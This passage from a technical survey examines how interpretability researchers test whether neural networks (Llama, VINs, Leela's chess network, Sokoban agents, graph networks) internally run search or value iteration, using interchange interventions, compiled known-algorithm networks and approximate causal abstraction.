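Much less is known about search in large language models. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses breadth-first or depth-first search. The prompt described rooms connected in a tree two steps deep and asked whether a path was valid. They assumed that each layer might visit one pair of rooms, and treated the pair with the most similar activations in that layer as the one visited. They compared this sequence of pairs with every order in which either algorithm could explore the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model gave similar results.

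The study also found that the final position of the prompt gave more attention to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in three. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025), a short summary of the study, suggests that the model relies on "policy-dependent shifts" of attention instead of a step-by-step search.

This is weak evidence against breadth-first search, because the mismatch counts only against an alignment with one pair of rooms per layer. A network that expanded a whole frontier in a single layer would also fail this test, and a tree this shallow needs only two rounds. The study made no interventions, so it doesn't show that the attention pattern produces the answer. Llama-3.1 is a 2024 model, and newer models may work differently.

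### Completing the case for the bottleneck network

Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck network is the strongest case so far, because transplanting its thoughts produced new answers that forward search predicts. It still lacks a test on single nodes. Its longer test graphs have 28 nodes each, so six thoughts would give 168 yes-or-no variables. Each thought has 256 activations, enough for a separate direction for every node.

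You could learn a linear alignment map on the shorter problems, with one direction for each node name, and then keep the map fixed. On new graphs with 7 to 12 hops, you would make the changes from the earlier table one at a time. The network may cover more than one hop per thought, so you would first need to determine which nodes each thought has just added.

Later thoughts can also draw on earlier ones. If you removed b from one thought and it reappeared in the next, the network might have recovered it from an earlier thought that still held a. You would therefore have to block access to the thoughts before the edited one, after checking that the network can still solve the puzzles without them. For the same reason, the final answer should come from the last thought alone.

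The same interventions should be run on the pause-token network as a control, since Aswal and colleagues found frontier-like patterns in a network without recurrence. A second control should change random directions in the bottleneck network by the same amount.

If removing the newest node from a thought delays the answer by about one hop, the thought holds a reachable set; if the removal stops the search, the thought holds a frontier. If changing single nodes has no effect but transplanting whole thoughts still works, the network may be searching without a separate linear variable for each node.

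## Intervening on value maps and search trees

A frontier variable is either 1 or 0, so an intervention can only switch it on or off. Value iteration stores a number for every node, and raising one of these numbers by different amounts should have different effects on the rest of the map.

### Raising one value

Besides storing these numbers, a network that runs value iteration has to compute each new one from the highest value among the next nodes, and repeat that update. You can test all of this by changing a single value. Suppose there are two routes from r to the goal x:

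r → a → b → c → x

r → e → f → h → i → j → x

With γ = 0.9, the value of a in the finished map is 0.729 and the value of e is 0.590, so the best move from r is to a. We then set f to 0.9, the value it would have if it led straight to x, and run two more sweeps.

| Node | Before | Just after the change | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
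| a | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| e | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.810 | 0.590 |
| f | 0.656 | 0.900 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| h | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The increase moves backward along the edges, one edge per sweep. After the first sweep only e is higher, because e is the only node that leads to f. The sweep has also recalculated f from h, so f is back at 0.656. After the second sweep the increase has reached r and disappeared from e. Neither h nor a should ever change, since neither of them leads to f. If you hold f at 0.9 instead of setting it once, e and r keep their higher values. (All of this assumes that each sweep updates every node at once.)

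The best move changes too. After the first sweep, e has a higher value than a, so the network should now go from r to e.

A smaller increase tests whether the network takes a maximum. If you raise f only to 0.729, e rises to 0.656, which is still below a, so r shouldn't change. If the network averaged the values of a and e instead, r would rise. Both new values for f occur naturally, so you can copy them from runs on graphs where f is one or three edges from the goal.

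### Why a ranking is weaker evidence

A network can choose the same moves as value iteration without storing values. For example, it could mark each node's best neighbor with a 1 and the others with a 0. It would then correctly move from r to a, but the marks don't determine how high f's value must rise before e overtakes a. Value iteration predicts that this happens at 0.81, because 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

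Even a ranking of all the nodes is not enough to determine the best move when edges have different costs. In the earlier example with costs, u has the value −2 and p has −5, and r can reach either for a cost of 1. If the edge to u cost 5 instead, the route through u would cost 7 in total and the route through p would cost 6, so the best move would be to p even though u would still rank higher.

An alignment map can recover the values from stored distances but not from ranks, because the third-ranked value might be 0.729 on one graph and 0.59 on another. So a quantity that preserves only the ranking supports the claim that the network stores which moves are better, but not that it computes this by value iteration.

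Very small values can also count against a value map. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines a transformer that learns to navigate from the experience in its input. A decoder trained to predict each state's value from the activations did best with a discount of γ = 0.4. At that discount, a state's value is 0.026 four steps from the reward and 0.010 five steps away. The paper concludes that this isn't a useful value function because it gives little signal to follow more than two steps from the reward.

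### Networks built for value iteration

In full, the value iteration network (VIN) that Tamar and colleagues built in 2016 works like this:

1. A small network converts a picture of the maze into a reward map.
2. A convolution combines the reward map with the current value map and gives every square one score per action.
3. The highest of these scores becomes the square's new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, with the same weights.
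5. A final part reads the scores at the agent's own square and chooses a move.

In one set of experiments, Tamar and colleagues used 10 sweeps for 8 × 8 maps and 20 for 16 × 16 maps, so that information could travel from the goal to any square. On new 28 × 28 maps, the VIN reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary image-processing network. Its learned reward map was very negative at obstacles and very positive at the goal. Its value map peaked at the goal, with values rising toward it along routes around the obstacles.

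That is how a value map should look, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the trained weights use it properly. Tamar and colleagues say only that the module "has the capability" of approximate value iteration. Written out, steps 2 and 3 are

V_new = max over actions a of [ W_a · R + W′_a · V ]

where R and V are the rewards and values around a square, and W_a and W′_a are learned weights. If training set all the W′ weights to zero, every sweep would produce the same map, and raising a value would have no effect on the next one.

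Trained VINs don't seem to be that extreme. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) trained VINs on 15 × 15 mazes with different numbers of sweeps. The network found a shortest path from 55.6% of squares with five sweeps and from 93.4% with twenty, so the extra sweeps help. But when the convolution reached two squares away instead of one, five sweeps were enough for 87.7%. In such a network, raising one value could affect squares two steps away after a single sweep, which can't happen in ordinary value iteration.

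They also replaced the update with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit that has no built-in maximum over actions. At each network's best settings, the LSTM version scored 99.2% and the VIN scored 93.9%, so good performance on mazes is not evidence for value iteration in particular. Their VIN also had 600 hidden channels, but the agent had only four moves in these mazes, so there is no obvious way to match channels to moves.

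Walls cause a further mismatch. According to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a VIN takes its maximum over all moves, including illegal ones, and uses the same transition weights on every square. It can represent a wall only by giving it a low reward. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) adds that VINs have difficulty penalizing moves into walls, which makes their values inaccurate.

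Raising the value of a wall square would distinguish a VIN from value iteration on the real maze. In value iteration, no other square's value would change, because no move leads into the wall. In a VIN, the values of neighboring squares should rise if the increase is large enough to make moving into the wall the highest-valued move. A VIN can at most match value iteration on an invented maze, where moving through walls is possible but heavily penalized. That may be adequate for finding paths, but anyone making a claim about the network has to specify which maze its values describe.

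### What a tree search has to contain

For tree search, the causal model has four kinds of variables:

- the candidate moves in each position,
- the predicted position after each move,
- the leaf scores,
- the backed-up scores, which earlier positions receive from the ones below them.

In the earlier example, the replies to your first option score 3 and 5, and the replies to your second score 2 and 9.

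| Change to a leaf | Backed-up scores | Your choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | First |
| Raise 2 to 4 | 3 and 4 | Second |
| Raise 9 to 20 | 3 and 2 | First |
| Lower 3 to 1 | 1 and 2 | Second |

Raising the 2 is the best test of whether a network compares lines of play, because the 2 is on the line that the search rejected, and a network that represents only its preferred line would have no such value to change. Lowering the 3 is less informative, because a network could drop any move that scores below a fixed threshold without comparing it with other moves. Raising the 9 tests whether the network takes the minimum over the replies. If it averaged them instead, raising the 9 to 20 would make the second option look even better.

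Finding a future move inside a network therefore establishes much less than a tree search. It shows part of one branch, with no scores.

### Look-ahead in the chess network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network didn't. These puzzles are less likely to have an easy shortcut. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting Black's reply.

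For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the small network's choice. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

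Some attention heads also connect the moves. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Zeroing the single attention weight that links those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. If the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the "rook heads" from reading the rook's landing square, except from the square it had left. The network could still use information about the move itself, but those heads couldn't pass on what the rook would attack from there. Among puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, this kind of block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

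These results and the earlier probe for the third move's landing square are strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the first one. But the experiments tested only whether the winning move would become less likely, not which move would replace it. The results also depend on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the rest, where zeroing the single attention weight did less than zeroing the other 4,095. And because Leela solved all the puzzles used, they leave out any where it might find the solution in its middle layers and then override it.

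### Two lines at once

Cruz looked for a second line of play in 609 puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then gave a high probability to one reply and one follow-up. The player's own moves landed on four different squares, so Cruz could patch each one separately.

Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back within each line, without mixing the two. This is what you would expect if the network evaluated both lines and chose the better one. The patching experiment is close to the test of raising the 2 in the example.

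The result still doesn't show that the network compares scores. The patched activations came from a board with a piece added, removed or moved, so the patch may have lowered a score, or it may only have disrupted the record of the third move. Either would make the network less likely to choose that line and more likely to choose the other. Each line also had only one probable reply, so the network never had to find the opponent's best option among several. The samples are also fairly small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz analyzed.

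| Tree-search variable | Evidence in the chess network |
|---|---|
| Candidate first moves | Two at once, each affected by its own follow-up |
| Predicted positions | The player's later moves and some of their consequences, but no complete future board |
| Opponent's replies | Probes can read them, but patching their squares has little direct effect |
| Leaf scores | Not shown |
| Backed-up scores | Information travels from later moves to first moves, but it may not be a score |

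The two studies therefore support look-ahead along at least two lines in some positions, but they don't establish a minimax search. Information may not travel back by a single rule. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 matters more when the puzzle ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. Cruz also says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

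### Editing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban has no opponent, so a search doesn't need to take a minimum over replies. Checking whether an edited plan has worked is also easier, because you can watch the agent play the whole level.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". They then added the probe vector for a chosen label to the network's activations to change the agent's plan.

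Researchers tested this on 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels by the long route. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. Editing the first layer gave a success rate of only 56.2% on the box levels.

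Editing the stored plan shows that it controls what the agent does over many moves, which is a stronger result than changing a single move. But the edit specifies which route to avoid and where to go instead, so it can't show why the network originally preferred the short route. Testing that would require changing how good a route looks to the network without changing the route. As evidence that the network evaluates its plans, Bush and colleagues give examples in which it appears to start with a bad plan and then revise it. The plans they decoded also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which fits a search that gradually improves its plan.

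### The parts of a Sokoban search

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. Certain channels, each a grid with one activation per square, are active wherever a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. They say that a search algorithm needs a way to represent states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing between plans, and they argue that the network has a counterpart to each.

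| What they found | Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that store the future path | Editing the box channels produced the chosen move 86.3% of the time | The plan controls the next move |
| Weights that extend a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets | Making the recurrent weights 20% stronger let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15 | The network builds paths with a partial transition model |
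| Negative activations at walls, which spread back along a path and erase it | Making them positive stopped the erasing in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones | The network backtracks from dead ends |
| Connections through which the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others | Removing them left two competing paths active in a test level | The network selects one path from several |

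The backtracking experiment is the closest to an interchange test, because it changes one specific part of the search state and tests a prediction about the square next to it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the score is lower in short-term channels because negative activations there have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions. They found the same kinds of channels, path-extending weights and competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

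The last row does not show what the competing activations measure. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which gives a value to each action in each state. The player loses 0.1 points with every step, so a true Q function would give a longer path a lower value.

One test used a level with a 13-square path and a 7-square path, which carried penalties of 1.3 and 0.7 points. The researchers wrote both paths into the network's activations, each stopping two squares short of the target, and let the network continue. It chose the longer path. When they stopped the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two squares short, it chose the shorter path.

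So the network favors whichever path connects first, not the one with the shorter total length. If both connect at the same time, it favors the one that connects more strongly. In ordinary levels, the shorter path usually connects first because the network extends every path at about the same speed. The activations would therefore rank most pairs of paths correctly, but not when an intervention separates a path's length from the time it takes to finish. This is evidence against value iteration with step costs, at least in these channels, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for a two-way path search.

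Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a mesa-optimizer, and regard the difference between its values and the training reward as benign. They also report behavior that their account doesn't explain. The competition between directions is biased, so it can break ties in favor of one direction. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes leads to a different, worse plan. The agent also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but they don't know what determines when it switches.

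## Networks whose algorithm is known in advance

Nobody knew in advance what algorithms the chess and Sokoban networks would learn. When a method seems to find a stored plan or a second line of play in one of them, you can only check the result by running more experiments on the same network. If the method finds nothing, you can't tell whether the network has no search state or the method missed it.

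Researchers can test a method on networks whose algorithm they already know. A good method should find a frontier in the networks that store one and in no others. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that researchers had often compared their methods with circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

There are several ways to obtain a network like this, listed here from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

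| Where the algorithm comes from | What you know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the weights, or compiles them from a program | Every variable, its location and its update rule | The network may look nothing like a trained one |
| Training rewards matching interchanges | How the network responds to swaps like those in training | Other parts may also affect the answer |
| Training rewards correct intermediate steps | The network can output the steps | It may not use them |
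| Training rewards only correct answers | The answers | Any algorithm that fits them is possible |

### A layer that computes the reachable set

The smallest example needs no training. In a graph neural network, every node of the input graph has its own activations, and in each layer it receives messages from the nodes that have edges leading to it. Give each node a single activation, which starts at 1 for the root and 0 for all the others, and let each layer compute

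U(v,k+1) = max( U(v,k), the largest U(u,k) over all edges u → v )

So a node becomes 1 if it or any of its predecessors is 1. On the two chains, the first two updates are:

| Node | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s, e, f, h, y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After k updates, the nodes at 1 are exactly those within k edges of the root, because a node is within k + 1 edges if it or one of its predecessors is within k.

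You can work out in advance the result of any intervention on this network. For example, if you remove b, the network restores it one update later, as does the earlier search that stores a reachable set. The network has no separate frontier, so if a method identifies one here, that result is wrong.

Textbook breadth-first search instead keeps a queue, takes one node at a time from the front, and adds that node's unvisited neighbors to the back. Suppose the edges are r → a, r → b, a → c and b → d. The parallel network reaches c and d together in its second update. The queue version expands r, then a, then b, so it takes three steps to reach both. It also has a variable that the parallel version lacks, the order of the queue. Swapping a and b in the queue changes which of c and d the search reaches first, but not which nodes it reaches in the end. On the two chains, the queue never holds more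 than one node, so this difference can't appear there.

### Training networks to imitate the steps

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained graph neural networks to reproduce this parallel search one update at a time. The same networks were also trained to imitate Bellman-Ford, which stores the length of the shortest route found so far to each node. Bellman-Ford is value iteration with edge costs, except that the sign is reversed and it works outward from the source. The training graphs had 20 nodes. The table shows how accurately three of the networks predicted which nodes the search had reached, averaged over all steps and at the last step alone.

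| How a node combines its messages | 20 nodes: all steps | 20 nodes: last step | 100 nodes: all steps | 100 nodes: last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 93.3% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 99.97% |
| Average | 100% | 100% | 27.2% | 21.4% |

On the larger graphs, the attention network gave slightly more accurate final answers than the maximum network but was wrong much more often at earlier steps. Veličković and colleagues say that last-step accuracy gives no indication of whether a network follows the original algorithm. For example, a network could mark every node as reachable at the first step. It would be wrong in the early steps and mostly right by the end, because the search eventually reaches nearly every node in most graphs.

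The averaging network also shows that step accuracy can mislead. It reproduced every step on 20-node graphs but hadn't learned an update rule that works on larger ones.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to 30 textbook algorithms, including breadth-first and depth-first search. For each algorithm, the benchmark supplies inputs, outputs and "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step. The hints help distinguish between algorithms that give the same output. All correct sorting algorithms, for example, differ only in their intermediate states. The benchmark also fixes arbitrary choices, such as which of two nodes to explore first, so that each input has one correct series of hints.

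Networks trained on inputs with 16 nodes did much worse on inputs with 64. The best of the five designs scored 51% on average across the benchmark's eight types of algorithm. Veličković and colleagues also warn that networks trained on hints usually don't predict the hints perfectly, and depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) rewrites the same kind of data as text for language models.

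More recent work with language models shows how much it matters where the state is kept. Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, fine-tuned two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to choose an algorithm's next action. An ordinary program carried out each action, updated the queue or other state, and put the result in the next prompt. On new graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, the models produced the complete breadth-first order 97% and 95% of the time, and the complete depth-first order 96% and 94%.

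The models did much worse on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes when edges have different weights. Given a correct state, they chose the right next action 84% and 87% of the time, but got all the distances right on only 13% and 17% of the graphs. If errors were independent and every one made the final distances wrong, 84% accuracy over about 25 steps would leave only about 1% of runs correct, so the errors must cluster in certain graphs or sometimes not affect the result.

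In this setup, the outside program stores the search state in the prompt, so you know exactly where it is and can swap it by editing text. The results show that the models can learn the update rule for a queue, but not whether they could maintain a queue in their own activations.

### Compiled and learned searches compared

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared trained networks with networks that run the algorithm by construction. They built the latter with neural compilation, which converts a program directly into weights. Their compiled breadth-first search needs about 500 weights. The activations for each node record whether the search has reached it, which node the search reached it from, and its own number. Attention then selects a neighbor that the search has already reached.

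This type of network can run the search, but training doesn't necessarily produce the same solution. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained many networks on CLRS data and tested them on larger graphs. They suspected that networks learn parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones, so they compared breadth-first with depth-first search. Depth-first search normally has longer and more complicated hints, so they controlled for length and complexity. They used a version of breadth-first search that expanded one neighbor at a time, which made its series of hints longer, and a version of depth-first search that recorded only which nodes the search had visited and where it had come from.

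| Training data | Breadth-first accuracy | Depth-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 94.8% | 11.8% |
| Longer breadth-first hints | 92.9% | – |
| Simpler depth-first hints | – | 11.7% |
| No hints | 98.7% | 16.5% |

The gap hardly changed, so neither the length nor the complexity of the hints explains it. That fits their hypothesis, but three algorithms, including Bellman-Ford, are limited evidence for a claim about parallel algorithms in general. The depth-first networks were also about 99% accurate on graphs of the sizes they had trained on, and Podstawski's models learned depth-first search well when another program maintained the stack. The difficulty may therefore be maintaining a stack on graphs larger than those in training. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) contains theorems about learning both searches from training data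 built from the algorithms' instructions, so the failure may be specific to the usual way of training.

The last row of the table raises a more serious problem for treating step-supervised networks as known cases, because networks trained without hints did at least as well as those trained with them. Part of the difference may arise because the first row mixes several training settings. The networks trained on hints predicted them well only in the first few steps, even when their final answers were right. Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that the hints "are not really used in the intended way". In the 2019 study, leaving hints out lowered accuracy on the last step of shortest-path prediction from 88.8% to 78.8% on 100-node graphs, but this doesn't show that the network computes its answers from the hints.

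In the CLRS setup, a network could predict hints without using them. It feeds its predicted hints into the next step, but it also passes on its other activations, so it could compute the answer in those activations and produce the hints as a by-product. One test would be to replace only the hint that goes into the next step with one from another graph and see whether the later steps change to match it. A similar worry applies to Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought network, which learned from written-out paths and still relied on a shortcut that failed on longer chains.

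Saldyt and Kambhampati also found that the attention in learned breadth-first searches resembled the compiled version only slightly at first, and then diverged. They therefore call these searches effective but unfaithful. The mismatch is limited evidence, because it counts only against the compiled network's particular way of running the search. They did not intervene on the search state, and they acknowledge that the networks may track visited nodes in a form that the hint predictor can't read.

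Compiling a known algorithm into a network and then training it further does not reliably produce a realistic network whose algorithm is known. When Saldyt and Kambhampati tried this, average accuracy fell to about 81% or 82%, although some runs stayed at or near 100%. The further training needs some constraint that preserves the algorithm.

### Training a network to pass the interchange test

Interchange intervention training does this by making the interchange test part of the training objective. You decide in advance which part of the network should hold a value such as F(1). You then do the same interchange on the algorithm and the network, and adjust the network's weights to bring the two answers closer. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights fixed and looks for the right coordinates.

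A network trained this way can pass every test on the chosen parts while other parts also affect its output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that computes 3x + 2 with three internal units, A = 3x, P = x and Q = x, and outputs A + P − Q + 2. Only A is supposed to affect the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying A from the source run into the base run gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which matches the algorithm. But copying P instead gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9, when the output should stay at 5, so P affects the output too.

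Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training, also swaps the parts that have no counterpart in the algorithm and penalizes any change in the output. They used it to make 86 small transformers, 85 of them with algorithms from *Tracr* (2023), a tool that compiles readable code into transformer weights. On the validation data, every swap had the intended effect in the 16 networks they examined most closely. In networks trained without the strict penalty, parts outside the intended circuit often changed the answer.

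Even this ground truth depends on the type of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that only the intended parts of the network mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but other parts also mattered when they replaced them with zeros. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### How well do methods recover the known answer?

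Gupta and colleagues used their 16 main networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC was the most accurate. It removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal affects the output. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, estimates these effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Its basic form did poorly, but a version that averages the gradients over several points between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and a method that did clearly worse on the new networks.

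*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network whose algorithm is known in advance. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so a random ranking should score about 0.5.

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based method | 0.81 |
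| Basic edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worst, which is surprising because it directly measures what the gradient-based methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they gave it fewer examples, since it is slow, and partly because testing connections one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, exact patching was among the best methods by a different measure, which compares the circuit's behavior with the full model's. So the ranking of methods can differ between networks.

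Researchers can also know the algorithm in advance from a theorem. *MINAR* examines a graph neural network trained on shortest-path distances with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. Earlier work had proved that such training must produce Bellman-Ford, and that the smallest possible circuit has ten weights. Three of the four methods tested recovered exactly those ten from 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit was slightly more accurate than the whole network. The full network did well on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit worked alone only after about 3,000.

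The other half of *MIB* tests methods for locating variables in ordinary language models and scores them by IIA. Distributed alignment search generally did best. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, did no better than individual neurons. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one, but no method found it convincingly. The best score in Llama-3.1 was 65%.

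The algorithm these models use isn't known. They may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect. Mueller and colleagues write that beating these scores "will require genuine progress". But Sutter and colleagues later found a carry variable in the same model family that does well on swaps even though the model doesn't seem to use it. A method could therefore top the leaderboard by finding a variable that plays no part in the model's computation.

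### From compiled networks to trained ones

A method that works on a compiled network may not work on a trained one. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and different variables don't share activations. A method that looks only at individual neurons could do well on these networks and fail on one that spreads each variable over many neurons. *Tracr* lists limited realism among its limitations.

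The networks from strict interchange training have more natural-looking weights, but their gradients are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap worked. This may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on them. The networks are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails even on these networks won't give faithful results on large language models. That's mostly reasonable, but because the gradients are so small, a failure could also come from how the networks were made.

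The most useful set of known cases for search would include networks that come close to running the claimed algorithm but don't. You could compile a forward search, a backward search and a search that stores only a reachable set into separate networks, then rotate the activations between layers and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The networks would behave as before, but no single neuron would hold a variable. A sound method should distinguish the three searches using the edge swaps on the two chains. The set should also include a network that computes the correct frontier but produces its answer with a shortcut heuristic that doesn't use it. If a method wrongly identifies this network as using its frontier, a high IIA from the same method on a trained network is poor evidence of search.

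## Approximate and partial matches when search is mixed with heuristics

A network that computes a correct frontier and then ignores it is an extreme case. Many trained networks have interchange scores well above chance but well below 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what such a score means. If 70% of the swaps succeed, the proposed algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

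### Four networks behind one score

At least four kinds of network trained on the reachability task could produce an IIA of 82% when you swap frontiers.

| How the network works | What happens when you swap frontiers |
|---|---|
| It always searches but makes occasional errors | Failures are spread evenly over the graphs |
| It searches on some graphs and uses a shortcut on others | Failures occur in pairs that include a shortcut graph |
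| It adds a heuristic's result to the search result | The preference for x over y shifts, but sometimes not far enough to change the answer |
| It searches, but a later layer can overrule the result | The answer read from a middle layer changes, but the final answer may not |

Take the network that searches on only some graphs, and let p be the share of graphs on which it does. We can count on a swap to work only if the network searches on both the base and the source. If it uses a shortcut on the source, there is no frontier to copy. If it uses a shortcut on the base, it won't read the frontier it receives. Both graphs in a random pair are search graphs with probability p², so if the remaining pairs match with probability q,

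IIA = p² + (1 − p²)q

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the IIA is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. A network that searches on every graph but errs at random on 18% of the swaps gets the same score. You also can't work out p from the IIA unless you know q. If q were 0.6, because more of the swaps left the algorithm's answer unchanged, an IIA of 82% would mean the network searches on 74% of graphs.

Scoring each graph separately distinguishes these two networks. In the mixed network, graphs that the network handles by search match in 90% of their pairs (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), and graphs that it handles by a shortcut match in 50%. In the network with random errors, every graph scores about 82%.

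A heuristic can also contribute to the network's preference on every graph. Suppose the preference for x over y is the sum of a search term and a heuristic term. The search term is +2 if the search reaches x and −2 if it reaches y. On one graph, the heuristic term is positive, so it favors x.

| Heuristic's contribution | Ordinary run | After swapping in a frontier that leads to y |
|---|---|---|
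| +1 | 2 + 1 = 3, so x | −2 + 1 = −1, so y |
| +3 | 2 + 3 = 5, so x | −2 + 3 = 1, so x |

The swap moves the preference by 4 in both rows. If you recorded only the answers, you would see a perfect search in the first row and no search in the second, so the preference is worth recording as well.

Language models combine methods in this way. In experiments on who loves what, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that an item's position determines the answer near the beginning and end of a list of 20 items, but accounts for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle. There the model relies more on looking up the name and on a direct pointer to the answer. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicts next-word probabilities with 95% agreement and also works on much longer texts. Position alone scored low mostly because it left out the other two mechanisms.

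### How far a network is from an exact match

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines what it means for an abstraction to be nearly right. Its motivating examples come from science, such as the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for predicting and controlling them.

Exact abstraction requires the network's translated result to equal the algorithm's. For approximate abstraction, you choose a measure of distance between the two results and take the worst case over all allowed interventions i and inputs b:

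d = max over i and b of distance( τ(Run(L_i, b)), Run(H_ω(i), b) )

The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction of the network if d is at most α. With α = 0, the abstraction is exact. (The full definition also chooses the best translation of the network's inputs, which isn't needed here because the network and the algorithm receive the same graph.)

This works well for a value map. If the network's values always stay within 0.02 of those that value iteration predicts, α is 0.02. Whether that's accurate enough depends on the graph. With γ = 0.9, nodes three and four steps from the goal have values of 0.729 and 0.656, so errors of 0.02 can't reverse their order. Nodes nine and ten steps away have values of 0.387 and 0.349, which are close enough for two opposite errors of 0.02 to reverse their order.

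The worst-case distance is much less useful when the output can only be x or y, because one mismatch among millions of swaps gives the largest possible distance. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over inputs and takes the worst case only over interventions, whereas IIA averages over both. This version distinguishes the two networks with an IIA of 82%. In the mixed network, the worst intervention copies activations from a shortcut graph and fails on 50% of base graphs. In the network with random errors, every intervention fails on about 18% of them, apart from sampling noise.

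The definition lets the user choose the distance, and this choice can affect the result. Asiaee compared a simplified image classifier with the original after swapping about half of its internal coordinates. Agreement was 67% when measured by the answers and 58% when measured by a score based on the output probabilities. With milder swaps, the two measures did not detectably differ.

### Combining several causal models

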